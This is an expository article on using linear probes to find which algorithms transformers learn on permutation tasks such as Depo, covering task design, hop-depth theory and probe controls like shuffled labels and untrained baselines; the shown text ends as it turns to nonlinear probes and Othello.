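# Probing transformers for the algorithms they learn on permutation tasks

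## Permutation tasks, transformers and linear probes

A permutation is a rule that sends each item of a set to an item of the same set, with no two items sent to the same place. Permutation tasks are small, made-up problems in which a neural network has to follow, combine or describe such rules. Because researchers can compute every correct intermediate step themselves, they train transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on these tasks. A trained transformer gives answers without showing how it reached them, so researchers try to recover the procedure from the numbers the network computes internally. They usually use a linear probe, a very simple classifier fitted to those numbers after the transformer has been trained.

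### Permutations, cycles and hops

Take eight items, named A to H, and this permutation:

A → F → C → H → B → E → G → D → A

A goes to F, F goes to C, and so on until D goes back to A. Mathematicians call this a single cycle because following the arrows from any item leads through all eight before returning to the start. Many permutations do not have this form. For example, one that swaps A with B and leaves the other six items in place has one cycle of two items and six cycles of one. Of the 40,320 permutations of eight items, 5,040 are single cycles. With sixteen items there are about 1.3 trillion single cycles, so a network that trains on random ones will almost never see the same one twice and has to learn a method.

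The items are also called nodes and the arrows edges. A hop is one application of the permutation. If π is the permutation and s is a start node, π^h(s) is the node h hops after s, called its h-hop successor. In the example, π(A) = F, π²(A) = C and π³(A) = H. Every node returns to itself after eight hops, so five hops forward from A lead to the same node, E, as three hops backward. In general, on a cycle of N nodes, h hops forward are equivalent to N − h hops backward. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 16-node cycles with questions of up to fifteen hops. Because the models could go backward, no question needs more than eight steps, and the researchers kept most of their analysis of the models' internals to eight hops or fewer.

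### Three kinds of permutation task

The task that matters most here is Depo, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta's FAIR laboratory introduced as a measure of reasoning depth (Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*). The prompt lists the edges of a permutation, usually a single cycle, in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of hops from a start node without writing down the nodes in between. For the example cycle the list might run

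H B, D A, F C, G D, A F, E G, C H, B E

and the answer to "three hops from A" is H. The size of the task varies a good deal. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses cycles of ten nodes and at most four hops, while Allen-Zhu goes up to 375 nodes with eight hops, or 125 nodes with sixteen.

In a different kind of task, the model must multiply a sequence of permutations, which means finding the result of applying them in order. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) is a mathematical study of a related task, in which the transformer composes permutations from its input with hidden ones that it must learn in training.

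The remaining kind of task is to find a property of one permutation. *PermuFormer* (2026) covers several, including the order (how many times the permutation must be applied to return every item to its starting position), the length (how many swaps of neighboring items it takes to sort the permutation) and the parity (whether the length is even or odd). The example cycle has order eight, length nineteen and odd parity.

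More than one procedure solves Depo. A model could follow one arrow at a time, so that four hops from A take four lookups: F, C, H, B. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes the task this way and gives its inherent sequential complexity as Θ(K), where K is the number of hops. A model could also join one-hop facts into two-hop facts for many nodes at once, then reach B in two lookups, A to C and C to B. Computer scientists call this pointer doubling, and the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. Both procedures output B, so as long as both work, researchers cannot tell them apart by accuracy alone and have to look at what happens between input and output.

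### Inside a decoder-only transformer

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In the simplest versions of Depo, each node name is one token. The network turns every token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token's vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read from it. After the last layer, an output head turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Models that work this way, predicting each token from the ones before it, are called "decoder-only".

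Each layer has two parts. The MLP, a small network, processes each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes three further vectors from each token's vector, a query q, a key k and a value v, and token i then takes in a weighted sum of the values of other tokens j, with weights

softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √m),

where m is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. A token whose key matches the query well gets most of the weight, and so attention can work as a lookup.

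The causal mask restricts this lookup to the token itself and the tokens before it. During training, this prevents the model from copying the token it has to predict. It also affects how a model can solve Depo. Suppose the list contains "A F" and the question is which token is one hop from A. The A in the question cannot get F from the A in the list, because that A comes before F and has no information about it. As Allen-Zhu explains, the efficient solution takes two attention layers. In the lower layer, the token F takes in a copy of its left neighbor A. In the higher layer, the A in the question attends to F, because F carries this copy, and retrieves F.

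Two layers are not strictly necessary, since one layer can collect nearly the whole context at a single token, and the MLP can then compute the answer from it. But this requires larger vectors. In a simple copying test with 500 tokens, Allen-Zhu found that a one-layer model needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while 16 were enough for a two-layer model.

The mask also limits how early the model can compute each fact. In the shuffled list above, F C is the third pair and A F the fifth, so the model can compute the two-hop fact π²(A) = C only from the F of the fifth pair onward. The two-hop successor of H is E, by way of B. The edge from B to E comes last in the list, so no token before the final E can encode that fact.

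Order matters in a list like this, because "A F" and "F A" stand for opposite arrows. Attention by itself takes no account of order. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, give this as the reason why transformers use position encodings, and name rotary encoding (RoPE) as a leading method. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the token's place in the sequence, as the LessWrong post *how far apart does a model think its tokens are* also describes it. If R_i is the rotation for place i, the match between a query at place i and a key at place j becomes

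(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_(j−i) k),

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they stand in the text. This makes "the token just before this one" easy for attention to pick out. RoPE acts only inside attention, however, and writes nothing into the residual stream. A name in an odd place and the same name in an even place enter the first layer with identical vectors, so any difference that a probe later finds between them is something the layers have computed. The older GPT-2 design works differently. It adds a learned vector for each place to the token at the start, and a probe could find odd and even there before any layer has run.

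Some models have no position encoding (NoPE). They still get some information about order from the causal mask, because the first token can attend only to itself and each later token can attend to one more. In practice this is not enough for Depo, where Allen-Zhu's NoPE models scored close to zero without Canon layers, the paper's main invention. A Canon layer uses learned weights to mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. With these layers, NoPE models matched RoPE models and did slightly better on Depo. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) also cites earlier work in which RoPE did worse than no encoding on certain tasks. Canon layers matter for probing because they give each token the identity of its left neighbor almost directly, while a plain NoPE model has to reconstruct it, so the two models may well parse the same list differently.

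### Linear probes

A linear probe takes a vector h from inside the model and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

If h has d numbers and there are N possible answers, W is a table with N rows and d columns, and b holds one extra number per answer. Each row of W produces a score for one answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On the example cycle, if C scores 3 and the other seven nodes score 0, the probe gives C a probability of about 74%.

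To fit such a probe, a researcher freezes the trained transformer, runs it on many prompts and records h at a chosen layer and token. The researcher computes the correct label for every prompt, such as the two-hop successor of the start node, and adjusts W and b until the probe gives these labels high probability. The researcher then judges the probe by its accuracy on prompts not used in the fitting, compared with suitable controls. Sesodia and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every layer and every hop. With 16 nodes and vectors of 256 numbers, each probe has 4,112 adjustable numbers, against 3.2 million in the smaller of the two models they mainly compare.

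The probe is deliberately weak. The vector at the end of the list might contain all eight edges and nothing else. A large classifier given that vector could follow three edges from A on its own and output H, and the researcher would credit the transformer with work that the classifier had done. A linear probe cannot chain lookups in this way. The transformer also computes its own queries, keys, values and output logits by applying linear maps to the residual stream (after a rescaling), so later layers could also read whatever a linear probe can read, though they may not do so. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form that no linear map can extract.

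Probing needs correct labels for a model's intermediate states, and ordinary text doesn't supply them. Nobody has an agreed list of the states a model should pass through while it completes a sentence about history. Sesodia and colleagues think this is partly why earlier studies of internal states had not settled whether models that reuse their layers run a step-by-step algorithm. In Depo, the labels come with the data. To find the node three hops from A, a model that walks along the cycle must pass through F and C, and a researcher can fit probes for both even though training never rewarded the model for producing either. A model that uses pointer doubling may skip some of these nodes, and the probes would show that too.

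Labels for the final answer are useful even when the intermediate steps are unclear. In the work on *PermuFormer*, the model writes some tokens before its answer, and the point at which probes could predict that answer varied widely between tasks. For some properties, the probes already did well early in generation, which suggests that the model had extracted the answer while reading the prompt.

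### A one-sentence report about Depo

A claim in the future directions at the end of the Canon Layers paper is central to this subject. Allen-Zhu reports that preliminary probing of Depo revealed strategies such as "positional parsing", explained in brackets as "even/odd position encoding", and "preprocessing of permutations before the first query". Allen-Zhu says the paper omits these analyses for clarity, because its subject is architecture.

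Positional parsing would mean that the model marks each occurrence of a name as a source or a target based on its place in the list. In the list H B, D A, F C, G D, A F, E G, C H, B E, every name in an odd place is a source and every name in an even place is a target. A appears in fourth place as the target of D, and again in ninth place as the source of F. Allen-Zhu writes these two roles as "→ a" and "a →". The name is the same in both places, so the mark has to come from the place. In Allen-Zhu's own versions of Depo, a name takes up one to two tokens, or five to seven, so odd and even must refer to the place of the name and not of the token. The model would first have to find where names begin and end.

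What the model preprocesses is much less clear. It could compute two-hop successors, so that π²(A) = C is available before any question. It could also number the nodes around the cycle (A 0, F 1, C 2 and so on), then answer any question with an addition and a lookup. Testing for these two strategies would require different probes.

Allen-Zhu likens this preprocessing to Brevo, another task in the same paper, where the model has to list everything a given item depends on in a valid order. Several orders are usually valid, and Allen-Zhu cites earlier work to conclude that the model must determine the whole order before it writes the first token of its answer. That argument does not directly apply to Depo, because a Depo question has exactly one answer and a model could do all the work after reading the question and still be right every time. If Depo models do preprocess, they learned to do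 so in training even though the task does not require it.

The remark included no data, description of the probes or accuracy figures. It also does not identify the model, which is a serious gap with Depo because a strategy found in a model that solves the task means something quite different from one found in a model that fails. On the version of the task with up to eight hops, Allen-Zhu's RoPE models without Canon layers scored near zero already at four hops, while those with Canon layers exceeded 50% at eight.

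The Depo probing analysis does not seem to have been published by December 2026. Version 3.0 of the paper adds material from a January 2026 talk, but includes only the remark about the probing. The shorter conference version ends before the future directions, and Allen-Zhu describes the follow-up, Part 4.2 of the series, as a study of larger models trained on real-world data. Other parts of the series do include published probing results. In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li report that the hidden states of models trained on artificial grammars linearly encode the parse structure of sentences. Allen-Zhu's record of such work is a reason to take the remark seriously as a hypothesis, but it is hardly a substitute for the Depo probing results.

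The closest published experiment on Depo itself is by Sesodia and colleagues, from October 2026. They probed the token just before the answer, after the model had read both the list and the question. Probes there can follow the walk from the start node toward the answer, but they cannot show how the model marked the names while reading the list, or what it had already computed when the first question came.

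## Setting up the task so that rival algorithms predict different things

Two algorithms that always give the same answer can pass through different intermediate nodes. Whether they do depends on the size of the cycle and the number of hops, so researchers have to consider both before training a model. The training data can also contain shortcuts, and a model that uses one may score well while learning little about the permutation.

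### The original Depo format

In Allen-Zhu's format, a problem begins with a start marker and the shuffled list of edges, each written as source then target. The questions follow, each consisting of a marker for the hop count, the name of the start node, an answer marker, and the answer. A problem has ten questions, or as many as there are nodes if the permutation has fewer than ten. Each question has its own random start node and hop count.

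The task has two variants. In Depo1, names are one or two tokens long, the largest permutations have 225, 300 or 375 nodes, and questions go up to eight hops. In Depo2, names are five to seven tokens long and use an alphabet of only four symbols, the largest permutations have 75, 100 or 125 nodes, and questions go up to sixteen hops. The last token of a longer name comes from a separate set, which shows the model where the name ends. Training mixes permutations of all sizes from three nodes up, with more small ones than large. The tests use only the largest size, at the maximum hop count and half of it.

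The model reads 2,048 tokens at a time, and Allen-Zhu fills this window with one problem after another. A window can therefore hold several unrelated permutations, and each lookup has to use the right one. "Before the first query" means before the first question about a given permutation, and that question may come well into the window.

Only the answers and their markers count toward the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Allen-Zhu chose this to save computing time, and it halves the length of training. It also means the model gets no direct reward for anything it works out while reading the list, so if a probe shows that the model preprocesses the permutation, the preprocessing presumably helps with the later answers.

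### Two smaller versions from 2026

Sesodia and colleagues write their sixteen nodes as the numbers 0 to 15, so six of the names take two tokens. Each list comes with five questions that have the same hop count but independently drawn start nodes. The researchers also used a curriculum that moved from easy questions to hard ones. The first 7,000 of 100,000 training steps used only one-hop questions. The range of hop counts then widened steadily, reaching fifteen at step 30,000.

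Their loss covers every token except padding, including the names in the list. Most of those names are random, but not all. Take the cycle from A to H again, with its edges in a new order:

C H, A F, G D, F C, D A, B E, H B, E G

Suppose a model has read the first six pairs and the H that opens the seventh. Only B and G have not yet appeared as targets. H cannot lead to G, because the arrows G → D → A → F → C → H would then close into a cycle that leaves out B and E, and the permutation is a single cycle. The next name must therefore be B. To be certain of this, the model has to join five arrows before any question arrives. Predicting B helps a model trained on every token, but not one trained only on answers. So if a probe finds joined arrows in the list tokens of a model trained on every token, the model may have learned to join them to predict the list rather than to answer questions.

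The version in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* is closer to Allen-Zhu's. Its ten nodes have single-token names from a set of twenty, and the loss covers only the answers. Each sequence has 71 tokens: three for each of the ten edges (a separator and two names), four for each of the ten questions, and one more. Each node is the start node in exactly one question. This version was designed to measure how fast a model learns, and it is convenient for that. It is less suitable for testing positional parsing, because the separator already indicates which name is the source.

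### Four routes from A to E

With the list above, the answer to "5 hops from A" is E. A model could find it in at least four ways.

A forward walk follows one arrow at a time, through F, C, H and B, and reaches E on the fifth lookup. If one layer first copies every source name into the target next to it, and each later layer does one lookup, the walk takes six layers in total.

A backward walk goes from each node to the one before it, and reaches E through D and G in only three lookups. These lookups require little extra machinery. In the pair "D A", the vector at token A encodes both A and D, and attention can use it to get from D to A or from A to D. But the model also has to convert 5 forward steps into 8 − 5 backward steps, which depends on the size of the cycle. The model can memorize this conversion in the sixteen-node task, where the size is fixed, but would have to count the nodes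 in Allen-Zhu's format, where the size varies.

Pointer doubling joins single hops into two-hop jumps, and then those into four-hop jumps:

π²(x) = π(π(x)), π⁴(x) = π²(π²(x)).

Every hop count is a sum of powers of two. For example, 5 is 4 + 1, so the model can jump four hops from A to B and then one hop to E, or one hop from A to F and then four hops to E.

The remaining possibility is that the model completes a table before the question appears. The table could list each node's successor at every distance, which takes 3,000 entries for 375 nodes and eight hops, or it could number the nodes in order around the cycle, which takes only 375. In the example, numbering from the first name in the list gives C 0, H 1, B 2, E 3, G 4, D 5, A 6 and F 7. Five hops from A is then 6 + 5 = 11, which wraps around the cycle of eight to 3, the number of E.

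Some of these four algorithms are compatible. A model could build its finished table by doubling, since the table concerns when the model does the work and doubling concerns how. Evidence for either would therefore not count against the other.

### How many layers the hops require

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the difference between walking and doubling decides which questions it can answer at all. The central result comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They study a task they call k-hop induction heads. Starting from a token in a string, the model finds the most recent place where the same token was followed by something, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this k times. They prove that a transformer with a causal mask and one attention head per layer can do this in

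⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops take five layers and sixteen take six.

They also show that narrow transformers probably cannot do much better, because the number of layers has to grow at least in proportion to log k if a widely accepted conjecture about parallel computing is true. The conjecture says that telling one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes takes a number of communication rounds that grows with log N.

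To test whether training finds the weights that the proof shows to exist, Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens and up to sixteen hops. The six-layer model did well up to sixteen hops, the five-layer model up to eight and the four-layer model up to four, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate steps of the construction in the proof. This is good evidence that transformers can learn doubling, at least on that task.

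In a k-hop string, a hop never leads to a later token, so each position can attend to everything required to follow its hops. But the next arrow in a Depo list may come later, where the causal mask hides it.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* gives a doubling construction for permutations with log₂ k + 1 layers and no causal mask. In each layer, every position looks up the position its current pointer leads to and copies the pointer stored there, which doubles the length of the jumps. The results go into separate parts of the residual stream, so a probe should find the one-hop, two-hop and four-hop successors side by side. The paper also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that, for any fixed L, a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot efficiently compose L functions. With a causal mask, the order in which the facts appear can therefore remove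 the advantage of doubling.

Merrill and Sabharwal, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), use repeated doubling to build a complete table. Their transformer decides whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. In each round, it checks whether some node k connects each pair of nodes i and j through paths it has already found. After about log n rounds the table is complete, and the final token looks up the pair in question. For sixteen nodes, the lookup happens in layer 26, and the construction needs n³ = 4,096 extra blank tokens as working space. Depo prompts have no such tokens, so although the proof shows that a complete table is possible in principle, a small Depo model may not be likely to build one.

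Related results suggest that more than one design achieves this saving. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove that an approximate form of attention that takes less computation still solves k-hop with a number of layers proportional to log k. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), models search a graph step by step, and the distance they can look ahead grows exponentially with their number of layers. By contrast, Sanford and colleagues prove that recurrent networks, which read a text strictly from left to right, need either k layers or a very large internal state.

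These figures narrow down which algorithms some Depo models can be using. Allen-Zhu's transformers have eight or twelve layers, and with Canon layers they reach high accuracy at sixteen hops on cycles of at least 75 nodes. They cannot be following one arrow per layer in either direction, so they must combine hops at the question or while reading the list.

The theory poorly predicts the depth needed in the sixteen-node experiments. If the k-hop formula carried over, five layers should be enough for fifteen hops. Yet at the learning rate that Sesodia and colleagues used to compare depths, no model with eight layers or fewer solved the task, counting each pass through a repeated layer as a layer. The successful models had between 16 and 32 layers by the same count, enough to follow the fifteen hops one layer at a time. Perhaps these models do not learn doubling easily, or perhaps the causal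 mask interferes.

### What each algorithm predicts

The table gives the predictions for "5 hops from A", which follow from how the algorithms work. Sesodia and colleagues tested the two walks against each other on Depo and found a forward walk in the model they examined.

| Algorithm | Nodes that should be readable on the way to E | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward walk | F, C, H and B | At the question, up to the token just before the answer | In this order, in later and later layers |
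| Backward walk | D and G | At the question, up to the token just before the answer | D before G |
| Pointer doubling | B if the long jump comes first, F if the single hop does | At the question; two-hop and four-hop successors of other nodes may be readable elsewhere | Two-hop successors before four-hop ones |
| Table finished before the question | None | Successors or cycle numbers of all nodes, no later than the last token before the question | Before the question; E then appears after about one lookup |

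The forward walk and doubling are the hardest to separate. A model may build the long jump from A at the question itself, in which case F and C, the one-hop and two-hop successors of A, would be readable there too. Then only H distinguishes the forward walk from doubling, because doubling goes straight from C to B. D and G are better markers, since neither the forward walk nor doubling passes through them on this question.

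Other hop counts would work less well. With two hops from A, the forward walk and doubling both go through F to C, so probing at the question could not distinguish them. With four hops, the forward and backward walks are equally long, so they would not differ in timing.

A researcher can also vary the hop count and record the layer where the answer first becomes readable. When the hop count rises from five to seven, the forward walk needs seven lookups instead of five, while the backward walk needs one instead of three. Doubling needs three jumps (4 + 2 + 1) instead of two, and a numbered cycle still needs one addition and one lookup. This comparison requires a probe only for the answer, so it is useful when the intermediate nodes are hard to read.

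### Shortcuts and gaps in the data

On a closed cycle, a model can shorten a long question by going backward. Sesodia and colleagues removed this shortcut by using 32 nodes and asking for at most fifteen hops, so that the forward route was always shorter. This made the task much harder. A looped model (one that runs the same block of layers several times) had solved the sixteen-node task from all five random starting points. On 32 nodes, with three starting points, it reached six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third. A model with separate weights in all 32 layers never got past one hop. With so little success on the larger cycle, there is not much for researchers to explain by probing.

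Going backward is never a shortcut in Allen-Zhu's tests, because even the smallest test cycle has 75 nodes, more than twice the number of hops in the longest question. But a model could still learn to go backward on small cycles in the training data. On a cycle of three nodes, for example, eight hops forward lead to the same place as one hop backward.

Repeated questions allow copying. In the sixteen-node task, the five questions in a prompt share a hop count, so when a start node comes up again, the correct answer is already in the text. The fifth question repeats an earlier start node with probability

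1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 0.23.

Sesodia and colleagues report that a model that copies earlier answers scores about 0.36 on the last question, which they used for testing during training. Repeats alone account for 0.23, so the rest must come from guesses on the other prompts. Under their stricter scoring of complete answers, a model that always wrote the same node would score only about 0.06. They required 0.8 on every hop count before calling the task solved. They scored the finished models on the first question, where there is nothing to copy.

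In Allen-Zhu's tests, all questions also have the same hop count, but the cycles are so large that copying could answer only about 6% of them with 75 nodes and about 1% with 375. The ten-node version rules out repeats by using each start node once, but this creates another shortcut. All ten questions in a test prompt have the same hop count, so their answers are all different. A model could therefore score about 0.29 by guessing among the nodes not yet given as answers, compared with 0.10 for guessing among all ten.

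Earlier answers in a prompt can help the model even when no question repeats. If the prompt has already stated that B is four hops from A, the model can answer "5 hops from A" with a single lookup, and a probe would find B even if the model doesn't use doubling. The first question about each permutation is therefore the cleanest test.

Kohli and colleagues describe a different shortcut in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). Their models follow a chain of relations between entities, and on long chains the last few relations could almost determine the answer by themselves. This can happen when a relation maps many entities to the same one, because the starting entity then hardly affects the answer. The researchers prevented it by making each of their ten relations a random permutation of 200 entities. A permutation never maps two entities to the same one, so the answer still depends on the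 starting entity however long the chain is. Depo's design prevents the shortcut in the same way.

The choice of hop counts in training can also determine whether a model learns at all. Allen-Zhu warns that models trained on one-hop and three-hop questions, but no two-hop questions, may learn the three-hop ones only after very long training and at unpredictable times. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* reports that a standard transformer without a causal mask failed completely when trained only on products of four permutations with four hidden ones. It succeeded when the training data also included products with one of each or two of each.

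The mathematical part of that work explains why. With only k-fold examples, a broad class of learning methods used to model gradient descent needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k. Getting part of the chain right gives no hint of the final answer, so training cannot build on partial progress. With easier examples included, the requirement grows only polynomially with k and the number of items. The proof relies on the hidden permutations, which Depo does not have, so it supports the warning about Depo only by analogy.

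The easier examples may also influence which algorithm the model learns. The curriculum in that proof uses one, two, four and eight hops, and each stage trains the layer that doubles the previous jump. Sesodia and colleagues instead extended the range one hop at a time, which seems a more natural preparation for walking. They did not train a second set of models on powers of two, so the forward walk they found may be partly due to their curriculum.

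## Fitting a probe and checking it against controls

Each algorithm in the last section's table predicts that certain nodes will be readable at certain tokens and layers. To test such a prediction, a researcher has to decide what the probe should read, where, and how accurate it has to be. These choices are best made before seeing any results, because even a small model offers many places to look. A 32-layer model has 33 vectors to probe at a single token, one before the first layer and one after each layer. An eight-hop question has eight nodes to look for in each vector, which makes 264 probes.

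### From a prediction to a score

If we predict that a model computes the two-hop successor of the start node s as an intermediate step, the probe's label is π²(s). The probed token must come after the edges needed to compute π²(s), because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Sesodia and colleagues chose the space after the question mark, the last token before the answer.

They generated 5,000 new prompts with five questions each, or 25,000 vectors per layer. They used 4,000 of the prompts for fitting and kept 1,000 for testing. Each probe went through its data 30 times, with a small penalty on large weights. The researchers then fitted the same kind of probe to shuffled labels and calculated

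selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with shuffled labels,

using only the test prompts. They call a node decodable wherever its selectivity is at least 0.5, and the first such layer is the node's onset.

In an invented example with sixteen nodes, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/16, or 0.0625. At layer 12, a probe for π²(s) reaches 0.60 on the test prompts and its shuffled counterpart reaches 0.08, so the selectivity is 0.52 and the node counts as decodable. If the selectivity at layer 11 is 0.49, the onset is layer 12, but the two layers hardly differ. With 1,000 test prompts, random variation typically moves the accuracy by about 0.01. A selectivity of 0.30 would count as "not decodable", even though the probe would be right six times as often as a guess.

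A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can move the onset. In the example, raising it to 0.55 would push the onset to a later layer and might favor a different algorithm. Running many tests also risks false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, 264 probes would produce about thirteen false positives. A threshold as high as 0.5 makes false positives very unlikely, so the greater danger with Depo is that researchers try several labels, tokens and thresholds and report only the combination that worked.

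### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling breaks the connection between the vectors and the labels, so the accuracy should fall to about chance. If it stays high, something other than the model's vectors is raising the score. For example, if one node were the answer to 30% of the questions, a probe that always predicted that node would score 0.30 with or without shuffling. Subtracting the shuffled accuracy from the original accuracy would remove this effect.

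The shuffled probes of Sesodia and colleagues never scored above 0.19, which is low but still three times chance. Perhaps the vectors for each node form a tight cluster. A shuffled probe would then assign one arbitrary label to each cluster, and if three of the sixteen labels happened to be right, it would score 3/16, or about 0.19, against the real labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the term selectivity, but its control works differently. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing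 its label.

Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could memorize almost any labeling of words, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Plain shuffling cannot detect this problem because the same word gets a different label each time. Nothing the probe memorizes helps on new examples, so even a very powerful probe scores near chance. Hewitt and Liang point out that their control labels are random for each word, not for each example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on overly powerful probes but omits this distinction, describing the control only as random labels assigned to inputs.

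*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A probe with its own attention step reached 87.98%, a linear probe 31.85%, and the attention probe trained on random labels 28.24%. Random labels give a probe no task to learn, so the last figure cannot show whether the attention probe trained on real labels reads out existing information or solves the questions itself. The paper nevertheless takes it as evidence that the probe reads out existing information. The shuffled control on Depo has the same limit and does little more than subtract chance. The main reason the probes of Sesodia and colleagues cannot follow arrows themselves is that they are linear.

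Copying Hewitt and Liang's control exactly would not help in Depo, because it would give each start node a fixed random label. A linear probe that can read the start node would score close to 1 on these labels, so selectivity would be near zero even if the model had correctly computed π²(s). Their control makes sense for parts of speech because a word's identity is a strong clue to the real label, but in a random permutation the start node's identity reveals nothing about its successors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the related objection that fixed random labels create a trivial task, which is best solved by pure memorization and looks nothing like language.

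A better control targets whatever shortcut the real labels allow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can use position alone. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes did better than this second control, so they were using more than position.

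### Keeping each permutation on one side of the split

Sesodia and colleagues first split their data randomly by question, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, so questions from one prompt could land in both sets. Because questions within a prompt sometimes repeat, nearly one in five test questions would have had an exact duplicate from the same prompt in the fitting data. A probe could answer these correctly by recognizing the prompt. The shuffled control would not reveal this problem, because shuffling gives the duplicates different labels.

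The later split, by prompt, keeps each permutation on one side. For one looped model, the researchers report four-hop results under both:

| Split | Onset of hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By question | Layer 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| By prompt | Layer 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |

The earlier method probed looped models only at the end of each pass through the four-layer block, so it would record an onset at layer 11 as layer 12, and one at layer 15 as layer 16. The two splits therefore agree. This comparison covers only one model, but such small probes also have little capacity to memorize thousands of permutations. The evidence that a looped model walks forward still comes from the earlier split, though there is no particular reason to think the split produced this result.

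### Untrained models

An untrained network still carries information about its input, so a probe may recover facts that the network did not learn from training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network trained to design molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had taught it something that the probes did not measure.

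One untrained copy may not be enough. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends probing many copies and calculating

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1),

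where B is the number of copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one test, the paper probed BERT, a language model, for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Every layer clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomized copies.

Sesodia and colleagues probed an untrained looped model on four-hop Depo questions, and every accuracy was within 0.008 of chance. They conclude that the signal in the trained model comes from its trained weights, but this control may be too weak to show that. Their looped models start training with the output weights of every attention and MLP part set to zero. If the control also started this way, its layers added nothing to the residual stream, so the vector at the space before the answer would be the same for every prompt and no probe could beat chance. An untrained model with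 random output weights would be a stronger control, because its attention would at least mix information from the list into that vector.

### What random inner layers can do

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how much a transformer can do with untrained inner layers. They froze the attention and MLP weights of two-layer models at random values and trained only the output layer and the embeddings, which are the vectors initially assigned to tokens and positions. The table gives accuracies for these models and for models in which they trained only the output layer.

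| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained, vectors of 1,024 numbers | Same, vectors of 16 numbers | Only output layer trained, vectors of 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Looking up a value in a list | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The lookup task closely resembles a one-hop Depo question. The input lists up to 30 marker-value pairs and then repeats one marker, and the model has to output that marker's value. The frozen models used the same two attention steps as the efficient one-hop solution to Depo.

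A probe that finds π(s) in a trained Depo model is weak evidence of a learned algorithm, because well-chosen embeddings can be enough to make random inner layers follow an arrow. Comparing the result with a linear probe on an untrained model doesn't rule this out. Fitting that probe is most like training only the output layer, which gave 17.7% on the lookup, so a trained model that scores 100% would look far better even though its inner layers could have learned nothing.

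Given these results, a stricter control for Depo would be to freeze the inner layers at random values, train the embeddings and output layer on the task, and probe this model the same way as the fully trained one. None of the four tasks above requires a second lookup, so they don't show whether such a model could reach π²(s). The Depo models of Sesodia and colleagues use vectors of 256 numbers, a size between the two in the table, so the result is hard to predict even for one hop.

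### Nonlinear probes and the choice of label

When a linear probe fails, a small nonlinear probe can show whether the information is present in another form. Research on the board game Othello shows how this can both help and mislead.

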